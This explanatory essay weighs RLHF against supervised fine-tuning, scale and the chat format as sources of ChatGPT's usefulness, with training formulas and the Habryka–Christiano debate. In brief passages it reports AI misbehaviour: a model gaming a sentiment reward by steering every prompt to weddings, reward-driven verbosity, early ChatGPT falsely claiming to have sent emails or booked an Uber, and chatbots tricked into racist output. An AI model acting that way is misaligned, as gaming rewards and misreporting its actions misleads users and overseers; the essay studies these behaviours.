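# How much of ChatGPT's usefulness came from RLHF rather than instruction tuning and scale

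## ChatGPT and the stages of its training

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 as a free web page. A large language model writes its replies. To make the model, OpenAI first trained a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and code, then trained it further on example conversations that people had written, and finally on people's judgments of which of several answers was best. People often credit the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for ChatGPT's success. Others credit the example conversations, the scale of the original network, or simply the free chat page.

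### A base model and a question

The first step produces a base model. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by repeatedly choosing a token based on these probabilities and adding it to the sequence. Nothing in this procedure makes an answer the natural continuation of a question.

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, continued with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues a prompt as though it were text on a random web page.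 A page with one such request may well be a list of them.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave similar examples from GPT-3. Asked in French to write a story about a time-traveling frog, it produced three more story assignments in French. Asked about a piece of code, it listed multiple-choice options, A to D, without marking an answer. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and noted that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. So GPT-3 had the ability to answer, but users could not rely on it to do so. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, found that GPT-3 gave usable replies on many language tasks when the prompt ended with the word "Answer", but that deleting this word sharply reduced the rate of usable replies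 on most of the datasets they tried.

### Three stages on one prompt

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 in three stages to produce InstructGPT, a model that answers requests. OpenAI later used the same stages for ChatGPT. The moon-landing request illustrates each stage below, with some invented answers.

First, a contractor reads the request and writes the answer that a good assistant would give, perhaps two sentences about astronauts who flew to the Moon, walked on it and came home. OpenAI then trains the base model to reproduce that answer. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

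$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|} \log \pi_\phi\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^\star$ the contractor's answer, $|y^\star|$ its length in tokens, $y^\star_t$ its $t$-th token, $y^\star_{<t}$ the tokens before that one, and $\pi_\phi$ the language model with parameters $\phi$. The expression after the logarithm is the probability the model gives to the contractor's next token. The loss falls as those probabilities rise. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. Some came from customers of OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which developers send text to its models, and the contractors wrote the rest. The team trained the model for 16 passes through the data. By the usual measure it was overfitting after the first pass, yet people's ratings of its answers kept improving.

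In the second stage, the contractor ranks answers instead of writing them. Suppose the SFT model produces four answers to the moon-landing request: A tells the story simply, B tells it correctly but in the language of an engineering manual, C strays into explaining the phases of the Moon, and D says astronauts live on the Moon. The contractor ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. In practice, contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

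OpenAI trains a second network on these comparisons. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\theta) = -\,E_D\left[\frac{\log \sigma(\Delta)}{\binom{K}{2}}\right], \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $E_D$ is an average over it. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine ranked answers from having more weight than a prompt with four. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. Suppose a contractor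 preferred answer A to answer B. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives an 82% predicted probability that A is preferred, and the pair adds 0.20 to the loss. If the scores were swapped, the pair would add 1.70, and training would raise A's score relative to B's.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. The team shifted them so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The signal is also noisy, since contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

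The third stage needs prompts but no new human answers or ratings. The model writes an answer to the moon-landing request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) PPO works to raise this quantity:

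$$\mathrm{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The model in training, $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}$, starts as a copy of the SFT model, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$, which stays fixed. The first average is over $D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}$, the prompts paired with the answers that the model in training writes to them. The bracket contains the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write a certain answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, and if the coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer's reward falls by 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,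 a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without some constraint, training can find answers that score well but that people don't like. For example, Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF that models become verbose because longer answers tend to score higher.

The last term of the objective is ordinary next-token prediction on $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$, the text that the base model first trained on. Here $x$ is a passage from that text, and $\gamma$ sets how much the term counts. Ouyang and colleagues added the term because PPO alone had made the model worse at some academic language tasks. They called the version with this term PPO-ptx, and it is usually what they meant by "InstructGPT".

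These stages took far less computing than pretraining the base model. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Training the largest SFT model took 4.9, and training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT but changed the data. According to its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022), trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted to dialogue. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO and ran several rounds of this process.

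### Two ways to use human judgments without PPO

OpenAI also had a simpler method, which it named FeedME, for "feedback made easy". Labelers rate answers from existing models for overall quality on a scale of 1 to 7, and OpenAI adds the answers that get a 7 to the human-written demonstrations for more supervised fine-tuning. FeedME therefore uses human ratings without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The model learns to imitate the answers rated 7, but it learns nothing from the faults of the others because they are left out of the training data.

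Direct preference optimization (DPO) does learn from the bad answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it half a year after ChatGPT's launch, so it had no part in ChatGPT, but it matters here because many later open models used it. DPO starts from a mathematical fact. For any reward function, the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty gives each answer the probability

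$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (usually the SFT model) and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, one can solve this for the reward and put the result into the preference formula above. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves

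$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\left(s_\phi(x,y_w) - s_\phi(x,y_l)\right), \qquad s_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$s_\phi$ replaces the reward model's score. It is positive when the model in training is more likely than the reference model to write the answer, and negative when it is less likely. Training on this loss directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Sources disagree on how much performance this sacrifices. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported results as good as PPO's or better, while Lambert, who has built several models with DPO, estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance.

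### The line of models and what OpenAI disclosed

Five model names recur in the evidence. The table follows the lineage that Ye and colleagues derived from OpenAI's documentation and adds the version of InstructGPT described in the research paper.

| Model | Date | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ("davinci") | 2020 | – | none |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | GPT-3 | SFT, then PPO |
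| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | PPO |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | SFT on dialogues, then PPO |

OpenAI disclosed less about its models over time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, listed the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for each of eight models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported that each was trained on 300 billion tokens. The InstructGPT paper gave nearly as much detail about its data, formulas and compute.

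OpenAI disclosed less about its models starting with text-davinci-002. It presented the model as one of the latest versions of GPT-3, at the old price. *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a forum post, dates the release to 15 March 2022. Customers could not have known that the model was built on a new base model, because OpenAI did not use the name GPT-3.5 in public until late that year. According to *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5* (2022), Leike said little about text-davinci-003 except that it was similar but not identical to InstructGPT and scored higher on human preference. For ChatGPT, OpenAI described the training procedure and said that the underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022, but it did not give the parameter count or the number of demonstrations or comparisons. It has also never published an ablation, a test of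 the same model with one training stage removed.

People were also confused about which models had been trained with reinforcement learning. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI named RLHF as its core technique and said that the resulting InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. A footnote added that the API versions used a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI promised to describe later. Hardly anyone noticed this. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post of November 2022, recounts months of discussion with dozens of people about text-davinci-002's oddly narrow and confident answers, under a title that blamed RLHF. Nobody objected to the title, but it then emerged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

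OpenAI clarified how it had trained these models in its "model index for researchers", a documentation page of late 2022. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the relevant entries, which list text-davinci-002 as trained with FeedME (supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers) and text-davinci-003 as trained with PPO and a reward model. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), the data-labeling company Scale AI called text-davinci-003 "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model". According to the index, the 175-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT paper had no close match on the API. So for most of 2022, people who thought they were trying RLHF on OpenAI's API were using models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

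Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is therefore the closest thing to a public test of what reinforcement learning added, but the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI warned in the index that its models might differ in their data as well as their method. Leike also said that the answers that earned a 7 came from a mix of previously trained models, according to an exchange quoted in a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. If some of those models had been trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 would have picked up some of the effects of reinforcement learning from their answers.

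### The question

It is hard to assign RLHF a percentage of ChatGPT's usefulness, because each stage of training works on the product of the one before, and PPO can only reinforce answers that the model already writes now and then. A better question is what users would have lost if OpenAI had left out one ingredient and kept the rest.

To see what each part contributed, we can compare ChatGPT with a version that lacks it. Without preference training, OpenAI would have released the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model on the same free web page on the same day. Without supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning would have started from the raw base model. Nothing would be left without a base model, so for that part we compare with a weaker one, such as the GPT-3 of 2020. Without the chat format, the same model would have been offered through a paid developer interface.

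People who credit preference training hold that the SFT model alone would have been a clearly worse assistant, and perhaps not one the public would have adopted. Those who credit supervised fine-tuning think that good demonstrations are enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and that rankings and PPO mostly refine it. Others credit the base model, since GPT-3.5 had the knowledge and skill before contractors wrote any demonstrations. Still others argue that developers had been able to buy access to nearly as good models for months, and that on 30 November 2022 the public mainly gained a free and easy way to talk to one.

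## The case that preference training made the difference

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, gave one of the bluntest versions of this view in early 2023, in a reply to Paul Christiano, who had led early RLHF work at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. Christiano had written in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF was not that important to the bottom line, since imitation worked nearly as well. Habryka found this confusing just after the success of ChatGPT, "where approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF".

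Habryka's evidence was partly about timing. He wrote that in the year and a half since GPT-3 (it was closer to two and a half), no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline. He set Anthropic aside because much of its staff had come from OpenAI. Then OpenAI, which did have a pipeline, released the most successful AI product so far. He concluded that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck, as he had been telling people for two years it would. He credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and guessed that the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT did far more for investment in AI than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

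The "only difference" claim is historically wrong, because ChatGPT also had a new base model, demonstrations of dialogue and a free web page. Christiano replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagreed, and called this the likely crux. He thought it would have been much harder to control the model in fine detail with demonstrations, for example to keep it from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. OpenAI relied mainly on RLHF to prevent the pattern that the blog Astral Codex Ten described at the time, in which a company releases a chatbot, journalists trick it into saying something racist, and the company either recalls it or promises to do better.

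A similar view has since become textbook opinion. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLHF "instrumental" in making language models more helpful, truthful and controllable. But it cites only the InstructGPT paper for this, so it adds no new evidence. A stronger case needs an explanation of what a model can learn from people's judgments but not from their demonstrations.

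### Judging is easier than writing

Most people would struggle to write a funny limerick about the moon landing, but could pick the funniest of four in a few seconds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on answers that contractors write, so their writing ability limits what the model can learn from it. Preference training uses their ability to compare answers instead. If the SFT model writes one excellent limerick in twenty, a contractor can recognize it, the reward model can learn what the contractor liked, and PPO can make such limericks common.

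Preference training needs accurate judges and many judgments. A contractor who cannot check legal arguments will prefer whichever one looks sound, and the reward model will learn the same preference. In *GPT 2 preference learning*, Gwern Branwen describes training GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, on about 7,400 ratings of music and poetry between November 2019 and January 2020. In blind comparisons, he preferred the new samples only 93 times out of 210. He suspected that he might have had too few ratings or poor settings. OpenAI had far more comparisons and a far better model, and ordinary readers are decent judges of letters, summaries and simple explanations.

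There is also a more theoretical objection, that training a separate reward model should be unnecessary. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, and the answers that the language model then writes contain no new human opinions. By the data processing inequality, passing data through an intermediate step can lose information but cannot add any. This suggests training the language model on the comparisons directly, as DPO does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why training a reward model first so often gives better results.

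They first proved that under ideal conditions it makes no difference. Any policy $\pi$ can double as a reward function if we score each answer by the log-probability that the policy gives it:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the functions of this form. The one that best fits the comparisons is then $r_{\hat\pi}$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training on the comparisons would have found. Next, use reinforcement learning to maximize this reward plus entropy, a bonus for varied answers that stands in for the drift penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

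$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \exp\left(r_{\hat\pi}(x,y)\right) = \hat\pi(y\mid x)$$

So reinforcement learning reaches the same policy as direct training. The assumption is plausible because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the language model.

In practice, though, the two methods gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained open models called Pythia to summarize Reddit posts. Both started from the same SFT model and used the same human comparisons, DPO loss and number of training steps. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, the team first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the team used the best and worst as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points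 higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the comparisons.

The team doubted five explanations for this gap, though it could not rule out that some of them contribute. The first was that a model's own answers are valuable training data, but the reward model had labeled those answers using only what it learned from the old comparisons. The second was that online training stays closer to the SFT model, but both versions had the same penalty for drifting. The third was that extra samples make the optimization easier, but nearly tripling the training data with new prompts barely helped. The fourth was that reward models can learn from a wider range of data, but online training still improved on the offline model when all the comparisons came from a single SFT model. The fifth was that reward models generalize better to new answers. They did, but they also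 fit familiar ones better, and that difference itself needed explaining.

The explanation they found best supported is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so it takes fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that are best by some simple standard, whereas direct training searches among all policies. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one of equal size.

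They also tested cases where judging should be no easier than writing. When the summaries were only two words long, online training added about one point to the win rate. It added nothing when they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To judge well by this measure, a model would need to know the human summary, which it could then simply copy.

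These are good tests because the explanation could easily have failed them. But both versions in the experiment learned from preferences, so the 10 to 12 points measure what a reward model and fresh answers add to DPO, not how far a model trained only on demonstrations would fall behind.

### Learning from bad answers

Suppose a contractor's demonstration reads "The astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket", and the model gives the last word a probability of 40%. The SFT loss on that word is $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92, whether the model put most of the other 60% on "spaceship" or on "submarine". A contractor who ranks the spaceship answer above the submarine answer supplies the missing information that "spaceship" is better.

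Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gives a more general form of this argument. A teacher who only shows correct examples can mislead a student by leaving out important ones, even by accident. If the student can propose answers and hear that they are wrong, the teacher's omissions matter much less. (Goldberg counts any training with an external score as reinforcement learning, so his argument covers more than PPO.)

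Probabilities add up to 1, so when supervised fine-tuning makes one word more likely, it makes the others less likely overall. This can discourage bad answers without showing the model any. Swamy and colleagues studied a method that treats each demonstration as the good answer and whatever the model writes as the bad one. They proved that the simplest form of this method changes the model, on average, in the same way as supervised fine-tuning. Bad examples therefore help only if someone has judged them to be bad, as people do when they rank answers.

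*Aletheia* (2026) tested whether training on answers judged bad, as well as good ones, helps models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learn to check computer code. One method used only good answers, freshly generated by the current model throughout training. A second method also used bad answers and did better at every size, even though less of its data came from the current model. The first method resembles FeedME, so the result suggests that FeedME lost useful information by leaving out bad answers. It is less clear how far this applies to chat, because a reply such as a letter of condolence can't be marked right or wrong as code can.

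A reader of Goldberg's essay asked whether a supervised loss on preferences could replace reinforcement learning, and DPO, published at almost the same time, showed that it could. This counts against crediting PPO but not against crediting preference training, because DPO still needs the rejected answers.

### Practice on the model's own answers

Instruction tuning trains the model to continue text that a contractor wrote, but in use the model has to continue from its own words. If it wrongly begins an answer with "Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1959", careful contractors will never have demonstrated how to continue from there. During RLHF, the model writes the whole answer itself, including any mistakes, and receives a score for the result.

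Supervised fine-tuning can also train a model to copy the phrasing in a contractor's demonstration even when the model could already explain the topic, such as gravity, clearly in its own words. Goldberg found this argument intuitive but was never convinced that it mattered much, because supervised training works well in practice. He found the argument about truthfulness more convincing, which is that demonstrations may train a model to state facts it has not learned.

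The strongest objection is that a model can practice on its own answers without reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared two supervised methods for training models to reason in fewer words. When the current model kept generating new training data, its reasoning quickly became shorter and stayed accurate. Fixed datasets shortened the reasoning only a little, and accuracy fell substantially. The paper attributes the success of reinforcement learning on this task to the fresh data, and suggests that elaborate rewards may even do harm.

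Fresh data may also matter less for large models. In *Aletheia*, training on the current model's good answers beat training on a fixed set by 13.6 points, but this advantage shrank to 8.6 points as the models grew. If the trend continued up to the size of GPT-3, which is more than ten times as large, little of the advantage would remain.

But ChatGPT's training, unlike these experiments, included several rounds of ranking and PPO. Each round could bring fresh human judgments of the current model's mistakes, so the information-theory objection does not apply across rounds. Other researchers have also pursued this approach, and *Humanline* (2025) lists eight papers that try to close the gap between offline and online training by repeatedly collecting new data from the model.

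### Goals that are hard to demonstrate

To stop a chatbot from lecturing its users, OpenAI could have contractors write a thousand answers without lectures, but these would teach the model to avoid lectures only indirectly. It is easier to mark down every lecture the model produces. The reward model can then apply the same standard to prompts for which nobody wrote a demonstration. This is what Habryka meant when he called RLHF more flexible about its target. Christiano thought demonstrations gave finer control, though he agreed that supervised fine-tuning worked less well.

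The risk is that the reward expresses the wrong goal. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and learned to steer every prompt toward a wedding party, as the most positive subject. Demonstrations of cheerful writing would not have taught it to do that. For ChatGPT, people ranked whole answers, and they would have ranked an irrelevant wedding last. The drift penalty also limits such extremes, though milder faults such as long-windedness still get through.

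### What we should see if this view is right

If OpenAI had released the SFT model instead, people comparing its answers with ChatGPT's should have preferred ChatGPT's by a wide margin. The gap should be small for one-word answers and larger for essays and long conversations, where writing a good answer is much harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to grow in tasks with many turns, though they did not test this.

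RLHF should make the largest difference to the worst answers. A commenter on Christiano's post guessed that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at producing good answers but much better at avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well a model avoids bad answers. Suppose the SFT model wrote something outrageous once in 1,000 answers and the RLHF model once in 10,000. A test with a few hundred ordinary prompts would probably miss the difference, but at a million answers a day, the SFT model would produce 1,000 outrageous answers and the RLHF model 100. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat as an example of this. Another commenter replied that the worst answer matters little to someone who generates five and keeps the best. That is true for many private uses, but it doesn't help a company whose chatbot's bad answers make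 the news.

The view that preference training made the difference would be seriously weakened if a model trained only on good demonstrations won close to half of its comparisons with a preference-trained version of the same model, and also behaved about as well when users tried to provoke it. A small difference in average benchmark scores would not refute the view.

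## The case that supervised fine-tuning would have done nearly as well

Christiano thought that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT's launch, he added that cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. He called the whole issue "mostly second order" for revenue, which he thought depended mainly on other things.

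Christiano was defending his own work against critics in AI safety, who argued that RLHF research had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. That charge would be weaker if RLHF had done little for ChatGPT, so he had an incentive to minimize its effect. Habryka, one of the critics, had the opposite incentive. Neither offered an experiment. Christiano came closest to citing data when he said he had seen comparisons of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without PPO, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO, that suggested "real but modest" effects.

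His claim was also limited. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, and he thought it cleaner and more flexible than the alternatives, some of which give developers no reward function to adjust. In a footnote he added much later, he called RLHF great but said that people overestimate its practical effect relative to the training developers would otherwise have used. Because he was comparing RLHF with the best available substitute, he could accept that ChatGPT was far more useful than a raw base model and still say that little of the improvement came from RLHF.

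ChatGPT had one of these cruder fixes, though Christiano did not list them. OpenAI used a separate tool, the Moderation API, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. OpenAI could have put the same filter on a supervised model, and it would have done part of the job for which Habryka thought RLHF was needed. One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that RLHF and a set of "kludgey random hacks" would impress a journalist or investor about equally.

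### Why rivals had not adopted RLHF

Habryka recalled Christiano arguing that the lack of RLHF was probably not a commercial bottleneck, though Habryka warned that he might be misremembering. If it had been, the argument went, companies that wanted sales should have adopted RLHF early, but researchers focused on capabilities were not working on it. Christiano himself said that his team had worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have done so once it mattered. If companies never adopted it, he thought, the most likely reason would be that hackier methods worked just as well.

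Habryka drew the opposite conclusion, that the market had not yet tested RLHF because so few laboratories outside OpenAI's circle had tried it. Christiano replied that John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder whose team built ChatGPT, would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. He wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano. Such teams would have been hard to find, since people moved between laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models before he left for DeepMind.

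Christiano's history of the project suggests that RLHF was also slow to spread because it was difficult to build. A 2017 prototype, on an older type of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up. The team that finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019 had to build a lot of infrastructure, and the method seemed ready for production only after a follow-up project. A rival could have thought RLHF valuable and still have been years from using it, so the slow adoption is weak evidence that it had little value.

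OpenAI's own choices are better evidence. It had a working PPO pipeline by January 2022, yet for most of that year it sold models trained with FeedME, its supervised method. That would be a strange choice if the lack of PPO had been the main obstacle to revenue. However, the customers were developers, who could check and filter answers before showing them to anyone. When OpenAI released a chatbot directly to the public, it used PPO.

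### Schulman's estimate

In the May 2024 podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. He did not remember which models customers could fine-tune at the time, but he thought that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have made something "decently close". Schulman invented PPO, so he had no obvious reason to play down its importance, but he was estimating from memory and cited no experiment.

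He also said that one round of fine-tuning on purely human-written answers would not have been enough. Avoiding reinforcement learning would have required several rounds in which the model wrote answers, people edited them, and the model trained on the edited versions. He reasoned that a model has trouble fitting human-written text perfectly, even when the text is excellent, because it may not be capable of writing that way itself.

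To see how editing helps, suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. For the training data, a contractor writes a good 200-token letter in their own style, and the model gives each token a probability of 20%. The SFT loss is $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, per token and about 322 for the letter, mostly from harmless differences in wording.

Now suppose the model drafts the letter and the contractor changes only the 20 tokens where the draft cites a law that does not exist. The model gives a probability of 80% to each of the 180 tokens it wrote itself and 5% to each of the 20 new ones. The total loss is about 100, and 60 of that comes from the correction, so training concentrates on the mistake. In the next round, the improved model writes new drafts and contractors correct whatever is still wrong.

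Editing requires some of the same skill as ranking, since the contractor has to notice that the law is invented. But the deleted sentence does not enter the loss, so the model trains only on the replacement. A developer could keep both versions and train on them with DPO, using the original as the rejected answer and the edit as the preferred one.

Schulman said this kind of iteration "looks a bit more like RL". OpenAI's procedure included some of it before PPO began, because trainers could use a model's suggestions when writing example conversations. If Schulman was right about editing, the SFT model in ChatGPT's pipeline was probably better than one trained only on human-written text.

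He also told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. OpenAI collected examples, about 30 as he remembered it, in which the model explained that it could not do such things. Adding them to the rest of the data fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples did not cover. This counts against Habryka's view that demonstrations would have made fine control much harder. But the fault was easy to describe, and nobody was trying to trick the model into it.

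Schulman also thought that conversations were better training material than the tasks OpenAI had used for its earlier instruction-following models. Those models had to complete a text helpfully, which was an unclear task for both the models and the people labeling the data. With chat, people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like, and the model developed a more coherent personality. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning for both kinds of model, so the algorithm alone cannot explain the improvement, which supports Christiano's emphasis on good dialogues.

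According to Schulman, OpenAI could also have gotten "decently close" to ChatGPT by putting a chat wrapper on the instruction-following model it had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before. That model, presumably text-davinci-003, was good at writing and poetry but worse at facts and at recognizing its own limits. Schulman thus used "decently close" for both a ChatGPT without reinforcement learning and one without the dialogue training.

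### Human feedback without reinforcement learning

The term RLHF combines two ideas, which one speaker separated in the software company Arize's podcast with Ouyang. Human feedback is used to train the reward model, and reinforcement learning uses that reward model to train the language model. A developer can use human feedback without reinforcement learning. The table sorts five training methods by whether people judge model-written answers and whether training uses a reinforcement learning algorithm.

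| Method | What people provide | Do people judge a model's answers? | Reinforcement learning algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SFT | Written answers | No | No |
| FeedME | Written answers, and ratings from 1 to 7 | Yes | No |
| Iterated editing | Corrections to the model's answers, over several rounds | Yes | No |
| DPO | Choices between answers | Yes | No |
| PPO | Rankings, which train a reward model | Yes | Yes |

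Four of the five methods use human judgments of a model's answers, but only PPO uses a reinforcement learning algorithm. So ChatGPT may have needed the human feedback in RLHF without needing the reinforcement learning.

Inconsistent use of the term "RLHF" adds to the confusion. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reserves it for PPO with a reward model, while OpenAI's launch announcement used it for the whole procedure, including the supervised stage. Goldberg defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include FeedME, as well as DPO when people choose between the model's own answers. His arguments for reinforcement learning therefore mostly support scoring what the model writes, and they do not show that PPO is necessary.

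There is a mathematical reason to put FeedME close to reinforcement learning. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if labelers give answer $y$ a rating of 7 and 0 otherwise. To raise the average reward of its answers, the model should change its parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\phi\, E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[R(x,y)\right] = E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\phi$ stands for the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. The right-hand side multiplies every answer rated below 7 by zero, leaving only the supervised fine-tuning update on the answers rated 7. So if a model trains on its own top-rated answers, its first step is the same as a step of REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms.

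After that step, REINFORCE needs new answers from the updated model and new scores for them, whereas FeedME used a fixed collection of answers that the model being trained had not written. Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about what to call this kind of training. One counted it as reinforcement learning if the model keeps generating answers and imitating the best ones. Another objected that supervised fine-tuning has no credit assignment over time, meaning it does not identify which of the model's choices led to the reward.

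Developers can also use a reward model without any reinforcement learning. Before ChatGPT's release, Schulman described one method to Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, in which the model writes several answers, the reward model ranks them, and the user sees only the best. If a model writes an excellent limerick one time in twenty, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including at least one. But every reply then takes 16 times as much computation to generate. In rejection sampling, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents it, the developer instead fine-tunes the model further on answers selected using the reward model's scores, so the extra attempts are needed only during training.

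Schulman also told Chauhan that the quality of the data often matters more than details of the algorithm. He was talking about human preference data, though, so his remark is a reason to doubt the importance of PPO but not of people's judgments.

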